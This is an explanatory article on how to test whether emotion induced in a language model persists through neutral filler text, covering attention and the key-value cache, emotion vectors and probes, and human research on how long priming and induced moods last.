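# Testing whether induced emotion in language models persists through neutral text

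## The question, and how a language model carries earlier text forward

Language models often answer a question differently after processing emotional text, even when the text has nothing to do with the question. Researchers can test how long this effect lasts by putting neutral text between the two. In a simple version of the test, a model reads a distressing story of about 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then 2,000 tokens about municipal drainage. Finally, it rates an ambiguous job offer from 1 to 10, such as one with better pay at a company with an uncertain future. On other runs, the same model rates the same offer after reading only the drainage text. Suppose the ratings average 6.8 without the story and 6.1 with it. What would the 0.7-point difference mean, given that the story has no bearing on the offer?

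The story is the *induction*, the emotional text or task that comes first and is meant to shift later behaviour. The drainage text is the *filler*, and the rating is the *test task*. The 0.7 points are the *spillover*, the effect of the induction on a later, unrelated task. The *lag* is the distance between induction and measurement. Psychologists count it in seconds or intervening items, while for a model the units are tokens or conversation turns. Repeating the comparison with fillers of different lengths gives a *decay profile*, the size of the spillover as a function of lag. The experimenter can then look for the *half-lag*, the lag at which spillover has fallen to half its initial size.

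### Two explanations

One explanation is that the story briefly activated concepts such as fear or grief, and some of that activation remained when the job offer arrived. The human parallel is *semantic priming*, in which people process a word or idea faster, or are more likely to think of it, after a related one. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) gives the usual example, that people who have just read "doctor" are quicker to recognise "nurse" as a word. A common account of this is spreading activation, in which memory is a network of connected concepts and activity at one concept raises activity at its neighbours for a while.

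The rival explanation is that the story put the model into a *maintained state*, a condition that outlasts its cause and affects how the system processes unrelated input. The human parallel is an *induced mood*, which an experimenter produces with a film, a piece of music or a recalled event.

The textbook predictions for priming and a maintained state differ. Priming is brief in people, so an activated concept should lose its effect after a short lag, and a change of topic should speed the loss because the new words activate other concepts. The effect should also be largest on test items close in meaning to the story. Moods last for minutes, so a maintained state should fade more slowly, survive a change of topic, and affect judgements far removed from its cause. On these predictions, spillover that persists through 2,000 tokens of neutral text seems to support a maintained state.

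Much of the current argument about emotion in language models depends on this contrast. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, suggest that the emotion representations the AI company Anthropic found in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represent emotion *concepts*, not the functional states those concepts refer to. As evidence of a state, they would want to see a sustained change in processing, for instance in how the model weights incoming information. They also describe emotion itself as "more sustained than a reflex, more bounded than a mood". By their standard, an effect must last to count as emotion, though duration alone is not enough.

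Psychologists have used an effect's persistence across a delay as evidence before, in research on whether incidental words can give people goals. John Bargh and colleagues reported in 2001 that reading words like "strive" and "attain" improved people's performance on a later puzzle, and that the improvement was larger after a five-minute delay. A goal explains that pattern better than an idea that fades with time. Ferguson similarly reasoned that a different effect suggested an active goal, not just an activated concept, because it appeared both immediately and after a delay. However, Harris and colleagues repeated two of Bargh's experiments and found no effect of the words, with or without the delay. Inferring a goal from persistence may be reasonable, but the inference is worth little until the immediate effect is well established.

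The two explanations are also harder to separate in theory than the textbook predictions suggest. In Gordon Bower's 1981 network theory, a mood works through spreading activation too. Storbeck and Clore (2008) quote his claim that an active "emotion node" passes activation to the memory structures connected with it, but say it is unclear whether this holds for every type of memory. On a theory like Bower's, the two explanations differ mostly in whether a recent word or the person's ongoing state keeps the node active.

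### From text to activations

Asking the same question of a language model requires knowing what happens to the story after the model reads it. The model first splits the text into tokens. Four tokens make up roughly three English words, so the drainage passage is about 1,500 words long. The model uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. To write a reply, it picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the computation. The *context window* is the longest sequence the model can process at once, and it has to hold the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Current windows commonly hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the story, the drainage text and the job offer fit easily.

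The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds its output to it. The running total is the *residual stream*. The numbers at a given layer and token position are the model's *activations*, which many papers call hidden states.

Most of the computation in a layer handles each position separately. The step that moves information between positions is *attention*, the central component of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. At each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value from the activations. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) gives the intuition: the query represents the information sought at that position, the key what the position has to offer, and the value the content it contributes. The layer compares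 the query at position $t$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $t$, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{tj}=\frac{\exp\left(\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp\left(\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_i/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The output, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) writes it, is the weighted sum of the values:

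$$\mathbf{o}_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_{tj}\mathbf{v}_j$$

Each layer runs many such computations, called heads, side by side.

Because the sum covers every earlier position, the model can draw directly on the story's tokens when it reaches the end of the job-offer question, even if the drainage text passes nothing along. *Re-reading* is this direct use of the induction text, through attention, during the test task. The story can also have an indirect effect. The model computed its activations for the drainage tokens with the story already in the window, so those activations can differ slightly from what they would have been without it, and the job-offer tokens can pick up that difference from them. This indirect route is closer to what people mean by a mood.

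Because attention weights sum to one, filler can weaken re-reading without anything resembling forgetting. If a head spreads its attention evenly and the job-offer question is 100 tokens long, the 400 story tokens get 80% of the weight with no filler and 16% after 2,000 tokens of text about drainage. If a head's scores (the $\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}/\sqrt{d}$ above) are instead 3 points higher for story tokens than for all others, each story token gets $e^3$, or about 20, times the weight of any other token, and the story's share only falls from 99% to 79%. Real heads vary a good deal, and a model's overall decay profile mixes many of them.

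### What the cache holds

Later text cannot change the story's keys and values, because each position draws only on itself and earlier ones. Software that runs a model therefore computes them once and keeps them in a *key-value cache*. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache, a phase called prefill. It then generates its reply one token at a time, computing a query, key and value for only the newest token at each step. The cache takes more memory as the text gets longer, as *More Value per Key* (2026) points out. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) gives its size as $2NLD\rho$ bytes for $N$ layers, $L$ tokens, vectors of $D$ numbers and $\rho$ bytes per number. With 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 2 bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token, or about 210 megabytes for the distressing story.

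The model can recompute everything in the cache from the text. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that removing the cache and recomputing everything from scratch produces identical tokens, and describes the cache as a shortcut rather than a store of information. Any trace the story leaves in the cache, including anything like a mood, therefore follows from the text and the model's fixed weights.

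A new conversation therefore starts with nothing from the story. Chatting does not change the model's weights, and the model can't compute the story's keys and values unless the story is in its context window. Some chat products copy notes from earlier conversations into new ones. The model processes these notes like any other text in the window, so an experimenter should switch the feature off.

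Some designs limit how far back a layer can reach. *Context Compaction for World Models* explains that a layer with sliding-window attention needs to cache only a fixed number of recent tokens. If that number is 1,024, the layer can't directly reach the story after the drainage passage, although full-attention layers in the same model still can. Other designs keep a compressed version of each token's keys and values. An experimenter should know which kinds of attention the model has before interpreting a drop in spillover at a particular lag.

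### Reading an emotion from the activations

Ratings measure only the model's output. To see whether an emotion concept is active at a given token, researchers need to find it among the thousands of numbers the model computes there, and they mostly use one of two tools.

An *emotion vector* is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, the Anthropic study to which Goldenberg and Gross were responding, built vectors for 171 emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, and averaged the residual-stream activations over each story from its 50th token onward. From the average for each emotion they subtracted the average across all of them:

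$$\mathbf{v}_e=\bar{\mathbf{h}}_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{e'}$$

They then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. Projecting the activations at any token onto $\mathbf{v}_e$ measures how active the concept is there. Researchers can also test whether the direction affects what the model writes by adding a multiple of $\mathbf{v}_e$ to the activations while the model runs, which they call *steering*. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) applies the same averaging and subtracting to 21 categories in twelve small models other than Claude.

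A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations $\mathbf{h}$. It computes a score $\mathbf{w}_e\cdot\mathbf{h}+b_e$ for each emotion, with $\mathbf{w}_e$ and $b_e$ fitted on labelled examples, and predicts the emotion with the highest score. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) describes a probe that takes activations from somewhere in a model's reply and predicts the emotion of the user's original message. A probe can succeed by detecting differences between its labelled examples that have little to do with emotion. Even a good probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

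A flat reading through the drainage text would also leave open whether the emotion persisted. Sofroniew and colleagues describe their emotion vectors as mostly local, meaning that they track the emotion relevant to the text at hand. They suggest that if the model does represent a lasting emotional state, it may do so in a form that linear methods miss, or implicitly in the keys and values, from which attention can recall it when needed. The job-offer rating could then come out lower even if the vectors showed no trace of the emotion for 2,000 tokens.

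### Where the human comparison breaks down

Someone tested ten minutes after a sad film may remember it but cannot watch it again, so anything that lowers their ratings must be something they carried through the interval. Reading is similar. *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* (Thamma and Heilbron, 2025) starts from the observation that people lose the exact wording of a sentence almost as soon as they have processed it. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) cites many studies in which recall declines with time $t$ in proportion to $t^{-d}$, where $d$ is a constant decay rate.

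Thamma and Heilbron write that transformers have "perfect memory of words within their context window". The standard design includes no decay, so they had to add decay to make a transformer forget. They did this by multiplying the attention weights by a factor that shrinks with distance. An earlier study of smaller transformers, *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022), found that they could retrieve individual words and their order from earlier text, with little disturbance from the text in between. However, training can teach a model to favour recent text, and some designs include an explicit penalty for distance.

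So inferring a lasting state from spillover works tolerably well for people but is weak for models. If emotional text still affects a model's answers after 2,000 tokens of neutral text, the model could have maintained a state throughout, or it could be re-reading the emotional text. Similarly, a person who could glance back at the film while rating the job offer might give lower ratings without being in a lasting mood.

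The time that passes between tokens also has no effect on a model. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, distinguish wall-clock time from "token time", a count of tokens. The model computes nothing between the user's messages. Unless the text includes a timestamp or a remark about timing, the model receives the same sequence whether the user sends the job offer after ten minutes or ten days, and whether someone typed the drainage text over an hour or pasted it in a second. The model therefore has no counterpart to any fading that the passage of time alone causes in a person.

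An experimenter can lengthen the lag only by adding tokens, and tokens have content. A psychologist, by contrast, can leave someone alone in a quiet room for ten minutes, which is a nearly empty interval. For a model, 2,000 tokens about drainage add both length and a new topic, and either could reduce the spillover. *Interference* is the loss that comes from the filler's content, beyond any loss from its length. A cheerful filler, or one about a flood, might change the job-offer rating in ways that an equally long passage on pipe diameters would not. An experimenter can hold the length fixed and vary the content, or vary the length and keep the content as uniform as possible.

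## How long semantic priming lasts in people, and what disrupts it

Studies of semantic priming usually find that the effect disappears after one or two unrelated words, but this result comes mostly from one task. In another task, priming has lasted through a two-minute pause and about 20 intervening words.

### Measuring priming in milliseconds

The usual task is *lexical decision*. A participant sees a string of letters and presses one key if it is a word and another if it is not. The string they judge is the *target*, and the word they saw earlier is the *prime*. The priming effect $P$ is the difference between the average response times after unrelated and related primes:

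$$P=\overline{RT}_{\text{unrelated}}-\overline{RT}_{\text{related}}$$

If participants take 580 ms to accept "dog" after "table" and 550 ms after "cat", the priming effect is 30 ms. Experimenters usually count only correct responses and discard extremely fast or slow ones. They also rotate the pairs, so that each target follows a related prime for some participants and an unrelated prime for others. Otherwise, faster responses to easy targets could be mistaken for priming.

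The subtraction doesn't show how the prime helped. Mangat, Taikh and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming*, describe three possibilities. Activation may spread automatically from "cat" to "dog" before "dog" appears. Participants may instead anticipate likely words, which by one estimate takes about 300 ms. Or they may recognise "dog", notice that it is related to "cat", and lean towards answering "word", since a nonword wouldn't be related to anything.

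In the last case the participant only has to remember the prime when the target appears, so the concept of a dog does not have to stay active during the gap. A language model can similarly attend to earlier text when it reaches the test task. Lexical decision limits how much people can look back like this, because they respond in little more than half a second.

### Time or intervening words

Each word between prime and target also takes time to read, so a longer list confounds the number of intervening items with the delay. In *The Decay of Short-Term Implicit Memory*, McKone (1998) separated their effects in lexical decision by varying the delay while keeping the number of items fixed, then varying the number of items while keeping the delay fixed. Longer delays and more intervening items independently reduced priming. However, McKone studied *repetition priming*, in which people respond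 faster to a word because they recently saw the same word.

For semantic priming, the evidence points more strongly to the intervening words. *Early dynamics of the semantic priming shift* (Lavigne, Chanquoy and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments that show two primes before each target, such as "hedgehog" and then "cherry" before "spine". In an earlier experiment of this kind, an unrelated second word removed priming for targets only weakly associated with the first, even though the target appeared just 250 ms after the second word. Weakly associated targets do show priming at such short intervals when there is no second word, so time alone does not seem to explain the loss.

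Priming held up better between strongly associated words. The first word still primed its strong associates when the gap between the second word and the target was short, but when the gap was 650 ms, the second word primed its associates more strongly than the first did.

### The standard result

In ordinary lexical decision, priming is already small after one unrelated word. Zeelenberg and Pecher, in *False Memories and Lexical Decision*, cite experiments McNamara published in 1992, in which priming was 30 ms with no intervening words, 21 ms with one and −2 ms with two (not statistically different from zero). Averaged across McNamara's experiments and those of two other research teams, priming was 26 ms with no intervening words and half that, 13 ms, with one. When people read the target aloud, the averages were 10 ms with no intervening words and 5 ms with one. Zeelenberg and Pecher also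 cite four studies in which priming disappeared when one or more unrelated words intervened.

Other kinds of priming last much longer in the same task. *Morphological priming* occurs when two words share a meaningful part, such as the stem "vow" in "vow" and "vowed". *Memory for affixes in a long-lag priming paradigm* (Gaston, Stockall and colleagues, 2021) reviews an experiment that put ten items between prime and target. People responded faster to "vow" if they had seen "vowed", but "pledge" and "vowel" gave no significant benefit. In French experiments with spoken words, a shared stem produced priming across 96 to 192 items, while a related meaning produced none even across 12 to 24.

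In eight experiments of their own, Gaston and colleagues found that shared suffixes primed across as many as 33 items. Their evidence for priming from shared stems was weaker than in earlier work, and similarity in meaning again had no lasting effect. However, one study they review, also with spoken words, found semantic priming across 12 items.

They attribute the long-lasting effects to memory for a repeated unit, because the effects were the same size however many words intervened. Leftover activation should have faded as the number of words grew. If they are right, an effect can last through dozens of unrelated words without anything like a mood sustaining it.

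### Semantic priming that lasted

Becker, Moscovitch and colleagues (1997), in *Long-Term Semantic Priming*, suspected that semantic priming lasts longer than lexical decision tasks had shown. People can often tell that a string is a word from its spelling, without retrieving much of its meaning. The researchers therefore asked participants to decide whether each prime and target named something living, which requires retrieving the word's meaning.

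In the first experiment, participants worked through 25 primes, five for each of five targets. After two minutes, they judged whether each word on a second list, which contained the targets, named something living or not. A separate group made lexical decisions on both lists. The second experiment used only the living-or-not task, with one prime per target. The third presented 116 words in a single series without a pause, with zero, four or eight words between the two words of each related pair, such as "iceberg" and "glacier".

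| Experiment and task | Gap between prime and target | After unrelated words (ms) | After related words (ms) | Priming (ms) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, living or not | 10 words on average, plus 2 minutes | 759 | 716 | 43 |
| 1, lexical decision | 10 words on average, plus 2 minutes | 597 | 587 | 10 (not significant) |
| 2, living or not | 21.5 words on average, plus 2 minutes | 709 | 674 | 35 |
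| 3, living or not | none | 868 | 776 | 92 |
| 3, living or not | 4 words | 859 | 817 | 42 |
| 3, living or not | 8 words | 883 | 812 | 71 |

In the third experiment, priming was significant at every lag and did not change significantly between lags. Becker and colleagues conclude that it decays "very little, if at all" over that range. They suggest that the dip at four words is due to chance, or that some of the benefit appeared as improved accuracy, since participants made fewer errors on related targets at that lag. The measurements are too noisy to rule out a moderate decline, though, and eight words is a short stretch. The second experiment is a harder test of persistence, but its effect was only marginally significant when the researchers analysed the results by target word instead of by participant.

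Participants may also have noticed that some targets resembled words they had seen earlier. Becker and colleagues designed the long, continuous list in the third experiment to make that less likely, but they acknowledge that participants may still have noticed.

If lexical decision misses lasting priming because it barely involves meaning, a version that involves meaning more should detect it. Joordens and Becker (1997) tested this in *The Long and Short of Semantic Priming Effects in Lexical Decision*. In one condition, they used nonwords that sound like real words, such as "brane", which make the decision harder and probably push people to consult meaning. Priming then lasted across eight intervening items, compared with no more than one when the nonwords did not sound like real words. They took the result as support for the 1997 theory, but concluded that a complete account of semantic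 priming needs a second mechanism.

Zeelenberg and Pecher then tried to produce lasting priming in ordinary lexical decision by strengthening the primes. Participants saw lists of words related to a missing word, with 12 words per list in three experiments and ten in the fourth. The list for "car" included "garage", "freeway" and "taxi". Each word appeared for two seconds, and participants either studied it for a memory test or rated how pleasant it was. Later they made lexical decisions about the missing words, mixed with nonwords that did not sound like real words.

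Across 144 participants, the average semantic priming effect was 0 ms. Words that had been on the lists showed 19 ms of repetition priming, so the participants had retained something. The study had an estimated 89% chance of detecting a 10 ms semantic effect, so a substantial effect is unlikely.

This casts doubt on the idea that processing many related primes for meaning is enough to make priming last. It casts much less doubt on the result of Becker and colleagues, whose participants made semantic judgements about the target as well as the primes. Zeelenberg and Pecher accept that result, and say their own lists might have produced lasting priming if the lexical decisions had required more attention to meaning. Together, the experiments suggest that the test task matters more than the number of primes.

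### Why processing for meaning might make priming last

Becker and colleagues explain long-term priming with an *attractor network*, an artificial neural network whose activity settles into stable patterns. Theirs had 269 units and was trained on 40 short words. Some units represented a word's letters, and others represented features of its meaning, such as whether it named a living thing. When the network received a word's letters, activity passed back and forth between the units until it stopped changing. The stable pattern for a word is its *attractor*, and the set of starting patterns that lead to it is the attractor's *basin*.

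In this account, processing a word slightly strengthens the connections involved, which deepens that word's basin. "Dog" and "cat" share many features of meaning, so processing "dog" also deepens the basin for "cat", and the network later settles on "cat" sooner. In one simulation, the network processed ten words before each target, the last three always unrelated to it. When five of the ten were related to the target, the unit for living things settled in 32.0 cycles on average, compared with 33.0 when none were. With one related word, the average fell from 33.9 to 33.3.

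The learning takes place among the units for meaning, so long-term priming requires a prime that activates those units strongly and a test task that depends on them. A decision based on spelling gains little from the similarity in meaning between "dog" and "cat", because the words have no letters in common. The account also predicts no long-term priming between words like "bread" and "butter", which often occur together but are not especially similar in meaning.

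Several related primes should produce a larger effect than one, because each strengthens the features it shares with the target, and the features common to all of them gain the most. A larger effect should also remain detectable for longer. The evidence that more primes produce a larger effect is weak. In people, five primes produced 43 ms of priming and one produced 35 ms, but the difference was not significant.

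In a 1995 model by Masson, priming comes instead from leftover activation. The pattern for the prime is still partly active when the target arrives, which gives the target a head start. An unrelated word in between replaces most of that pattern, but a row of Xs doesn't because it has no meaning. Becker and colleagues think people have both mechanisms, with leftover activation lasting seconds and learning lasting longer. They can't say how much longer because they left forgetting out of their simulation.

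Lasting priming also seems to depend on doing a similar task both times. Vriezen and colleagues found that people who had judged the size of the thing a word named later responded faster to that word when judging the thing's dimensions, but not when deciding whether it was living.

Woltz asked people whether two words meant the same. Judging "moist" and "damp" made them faster on "soggy" and "wet" many items later, but judging "moist" and "moist" did not make them faster on "damp" and "damp". He concluded that people had mainly become quicker at comparing meanings, and that the meanings had not become easier to retrieve. Becker and colleagues reply that comparison may be the slowest step in Woltz's task, in which case faster retrieval would barely show.

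### A decay curve for repeated words

The best-known numerical curve in this literature describes repetition priming. Merema and Speelman (2015), in *The Interdependence of Long- and Short-Term Components in Unmasked Repetition Priming*, quote the function that Elinor McKone fitted to lexical decision data in 1995:

$$P=93.5\,e^{-0.63L}+49.1$$

$P$ is priming in milliseconds and $L$ is the number of intervening items. The function has a fading part, which starts at 93.5 ms, and a lasting part of 49.1 ms.

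- At $L=0$, the fading part is at full strength and total priming is $93.5+49.1=142.6$ ms.
- At $L=1$, $e^{-0.63}$ is about 0.53, which leaves 49.8 ms of the fading part and a total of 98.9 ms.
- At $L=5$, $e^{-3.15}$ is about 0.04, which leaves 4.0 ms and a total of 53.1 ms.

The fading part halves roughly every 1.1 items. Total priming takes about 2.3 items to fall to half its initial size, but according to the formula it never falls as low as a third. On its own, the half-lag of 2.3 items would make the effect look short-lived.

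The function accounted for 98% of the variance in how priming decayed, and McKone found no further significant loss after three items, or about eight seconds. In *Acquisition of Novel Traces in Short-term Implicit Memory*, McKone and Trynes describe the result as a short-lived effect on top of a long-term one. McKone also separated the two because the short-lived effect disappeared almost immediately for nonwords, and word frequency affected only the long-term one.

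Merema and Speelman doubt that there is a permanent floor. In their own experiment, repeating a word immediately cut response time by 27%, and repeating it after about 330 items, or seven minutes, cut it by 10%. They fitted a single curve that keeps falling ever more slowly:

$$y=26.67\,i^{-0.169}$$

Here $y$ is the percentage reduction in response time and $i$ is the item delay, with immediate repetition counted as 1. The curve explains 99.8% of the variance, but it has two free parameters and was fitted to only four averages.

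None of those averages covers delays between immediate repetition and about 77 items, so the experiment could not have detected a fast loss over the first few items. The two curves differ most there. One intervening item removes 31% of the initial priming according to McKone's function and 11% according to Merema and Speelman's. Both sets of data would be consistent with priming that drops quickly at first and then declines too slowly to notice over a handful of items. The same problem arises when fitting decay curves to a model's answers.

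### What the priming explanation predicts for a model

The distressing story from the earlier example is about 300 words long, with many words related to the same few ideas, and the job-offer rating that follows depends on meaning. This is closer to the conditions in which Becker and colleagues found lasting priming than to a single word followed by a spelling check. They suggest that connected text may have long-term effects, citing work by Hess, Foss and Carroll in which the wider context predicted priming more consistently than the single preceding word did. We therefore can't safely assume that priming would be brief, and spillover that survives the filler does not by itself count against the priming explanation. The two-minute pause in the human experiments is already within the time an induced mood can last.

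A deployed language model's weights stay fixed, so it cannot learn in the same way that Becker and colleagues propose people do. But activated concepts could have a similarly long-lasting effect because the model re-reads earlier text.

An experimenter also can't work out from the human results how much filler would be enough. The widest gap in Becker and colleagues' experiments averaged 21.5 words plus a pause, whereas the drainage passage is about 1,500 words long. Those experiments measured priming as a difference in speed, and there is no way to convert 35 ms into points on a ten-point rating.

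The human results give firmer guidance about which answers should change. Semantic priming lasted when the prime and target were close in meaning and people made the same kind of judgement about both. If a story about someone being made redundant lowers a model's ratings of an insecure job 2,000 tokens later, but not its ratings of a holiday or a recipe, long-term priming remains a good explanation despite the lag. It would be a much weaker explanation if all three ratings fell by similar amounts.

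## How long induced moods last in people, and what distraction does to them

The maintained-state explanation predicts lasting spillover because human moods last for minutes. But some sad moods become undetectable within two minutes, while others are still detectable after 20 or 30. A demanding task may also remove a mood that would have lasted through an easier task.

### How experimenters induce a mood

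Velten published one of the first standard procedures for inducing moods in 1968. Participants read 60 short sentences about everyday life, such as "I feel terribly tired", and try to experience the mood the sentences express. *Duration of mood effects following a Japanese version of the mood induction task* (Monno, Nawa and Yamagishi, 2024) describes two other common methods, playing music and asking people to recall emotional events from their own lives, and a later procedure by Robinson and colleagues that combines all three. Other experimenters show films or series of disturbing pictures, which can change people's mood without any instruction to feel something. When participants are told to try to feel a mood, some may report the one they think the experimenter wants.

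Experimenters mostly measure induced moods by asking people how they feel. One common questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), lists 20 words such as "active" and asks how well each describes the person's current mood. It gives separate scores for positive and negative affect, because a person's good feelings can drop without their bad feelings rising. Another, the Self-Assessment Manikin, has separate scales for pleasure and arousal. Some studies add physical measures such as skin conductance, which rises with arousal.

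### Eight minutes after a film

Most experiments measure mood once before the induction and once after it. This shows whether the induction worked, but not how long the mood lasted. Kuijsters, Redi and colleagues (2016) measured mood straight after the induction and then every two minutes for eight minutes in *Inducing Sadness and Anxiousness through Visual Media*. They randomly assigned 30 students and staff at two Dutch universities to a sad group or an anxious group. On three separate days, each person saw a slideshow of 20 pictures, a short film clip and a longer one, in random order.

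Between ratings, the participants watched kaleidoscope patterns. In a pilot test, people with nothing to look at had become bored and annoyed, which could have changed their mood ratings.

The researchers compared each pleasure rating with the same person's rating before the induction. They found that a logarithmic curve fitted the recovery better than a straight line:

$$\Delta(t)=a+b\ln(t+1)$$

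Here $\Delta$ is the change in pleasure from baseline, $t$ is minutes since the induction ended, $a$ is the initial drop and $b$ is the rate of recovery. The last column of the table shows the half-lag for each induction, found by setting $\Delta(t)=a/2$.

| Induction | Length (min:s) | Initial drop in pleasure (fitted) | Last rating significantly below baseline | Half-lag from the fitted curve |
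|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Sad, short film (*The Champ*) | 2:51 | 2.36 | 6 min | 3.5 min |
| Sad, long film (*Schindler's List*) | 10:08 | 2.30 | 2 min | 2.5 min |
| Sad, slideshow | 1:40 | 1.85 | straight after | 2.3 min |
| Anxious, short film (*The Silence of the Lambs*) | 3:29 | 1.90 | 6 min | 3.5 min |
| Anxious, long film (*The Deer Hunter*) | 9:41 | 2.27 | 8 min (but not at 4 min) | 4.6 min |
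| Anxious, slideshow | 1:40 | 1.50 | 2 min | 2.5 min |

For the clip from *The Champ*, in which a boy cries at his father's death, the fitted curve starts 2.36 points below baseline. It is 1.50 points below after two minutes, 1.09 after four and 0.63 after eight. Most of the mood effect fades early, as in the priming curves. The fit is loose, though, with time accounting for only 13% to 30% of the variation in the pleasure ratings. The curve also cannot hold for long, because it crosses the baseline after about 19 minutes and keeps rising.

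The times at which ratings stopped being significantly below baseline probably exaggerate the differences between inductions. Within each group, pleasure ratings did not recover at significantly different rates after the films and the slideshow. Some films caused a larger initial drop, and a mood that starts stronger stays detectable for longer even if it fades at the same rate.

With only 15 people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a weak mood. Kuijsters and colleagues give effect sizes as $r$, which here reflects how consistently people's ratings had fallen. Straight after each of the short films, $r$ was 0.63. By eight minutes, neither effect met the study's strict threshold for significance, but the test statistics imply values of about 0.41 and 0.42, so the sadness and anxiety may well have lasted longer than six minutes.

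How long a mood lasts also depends on which part of it the experimenter measures. In the anxious group, self-rated arousal was no longer significantly above baseline two minutes after any of the inductions, although pleasure was still down. Skin conductance stayed raised for the full eight minutes after the clip from *The Deer Hunter*.

### Whether a mood survives a task

Kaleidoscope patterns ask little of anyone. Most experiments that use moods follow the induction with a real task, and the results vary more.

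Monno and colleagues gave Japanese university students the combined procedure online. The students read 60 sentences, each on screen for at least 12 seconds, while they listened to music and recalled related events from their own lives. Afterwards they solved puzzles from the Tower of London, a planning test in which people work out the smallest number of moves needed to rearrange coloured balls. The puzzles took 19 minutes on average. The analysis covered 134 people, with 25 to 30 in each of five groups.

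The induction worked. In the negative group, sadness rose by 12.0 points on a 100-point scale and happiness fell by 17.2. Cohen's $d$, here the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, was 0.50 for sadness and 0.80 for happiness. After the puzzles, sadness was only 0.8 points above baseline, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the longer mood questionnaire, sadness had fallen below its starting level.

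After the puzzles, happiness was still 7.5 points below baseline in people who had the sad induction ($d=0.51$), but this is poor evidence that their sadness lasted. In the three neutral groups, which had no sad induction, happiness was even lower at the same point, between 12.7 and 18.3 points below baseline. The long series of puzzles may explain the drop better.

Material that an experimenter considers neutral can change people's mood. Monno and colleagues had two of their neutral groups listen to "Neptune" from Holst's *The Planets*, which the original procedure uses as neutral music. In one of these groups, happiness fell by 23.2 points during the induction, more than in the negative group. When asked what had influenced their mood most, the first participants most often named the music. The researchers then recruited another group and played it recordings of crickets or a street near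 a school. Happiness still fell, but by only 7.7 points. Without several neutral groups, the researchers might not have noticed the music's effect.

A larger experiment also found that a sad mood disappeared during a task. In *Positive and negative mood states do not influence cross-modal auditory distraction* (Kaiser, Buchner and Bell, 2021), half of the 210 participants spent four minutes recalling the saddest event of their lives and five minutes writing about it, with sad music playing. The other half did the same with their last trip to the grocery store. Everyone then completed 24 trials of *serial recall*, in which they had to remember eight digits in order while ignoring spoken words.

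Right after the induction, the sad group reported much more negative affect than the neutral group. The induction accounted for about 27% of the variance in the scores (partial eta squared = 0.27), which converts to a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations between the groups. After serial recall, the difference was no longer significant, with a partial eta squared of 0.01, or about 0.15 standard deviations.

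In two further experiments, Kaiser and colleagues used emotional pictures instead and showed another one before each trial. This time the difference in negative affect lasted, with a partial eta squared of 0.15 before the task and 0.11 after it. For positive affect, the values were 0.06 and 0.03. Participants could evidently be in a bad mood during serial recall if something kept renewing it.

The clearest evidence that sadness can last through a task also comes from a study that kept renewing the mood. In *Low Mood Leads to Increased Empathic Distress at Seeing Others' Pain*, Cao, Dingle and colleagues (2017) played sad music for six minutes while participants read statements such as "There is no hope." The participants then watched videos of people being touched on the cheek with a needle or a cotton tip, and rated how distressing each video was. In both samples, of 26 and 46 people, sadness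 was still clearly higher at the end than in the neutral condition. However, the sad music, which had helped induce the mood, kept playing during the videos to maintain it, so the experiment doesn't show how long the sadness would have lasted without the music.

In *Mind wandering during attention performance*, Jonkman, Markus and colleagues (2017) used music and statements to induce a negative or positive mood in 90 students. They turned both off for the task that followed, in which the students watched a series of 615 digits and pressed a key for every digit except 3. In the negative group, mood did not change significantly between the start and end of the task. In the positive group, positive affect fell and negative affect rose.

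The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't establish that negative moods persist while positive ones fade. Hundreds of digits in a row would probably lower most people's mood. The induced sadness may have faded while boredom took its place, leaving the average unchanged. The same task would make a positive mood appear to fade quickly. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter needs to know how the task affects people who have had no emotional induction. Tests on language models likewise require knowing how the filler text affects a model without an induction.

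### Why a demanding task weakens a mood

One explanation for these mixed results involves *working memory*, the limited capacity people use to keep information in mind and work with it. A distressing picture continues to upset people partly because they keep thinking about it, which uses working memory. A task that also uses working memory leaves less for the distressing thoughts, so the feeling weakens.

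*Clearing the mind* (Van Dillen and Koole, 2007) reports three experiments in which participants saw a neutral, weakly negative or strongly negative picture and then rated their mood. The first experiment compared doing a task before the rating with doing none, the second varied how complex the task was, and the third varied how predictable it was. In all three, people reported less negative moods after negative pictures when the task placed higher demands on working memory. With high demands, strongly negative pictures no longer left people feeling worse than weakly negative ones.

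The demands of the task made no difference to mood after neutral pictures, so a harder task did not simply cheer people up. Participants did a task in both conditions of the second and third experiments, so the result is hard to attribute to a change of topic alone.

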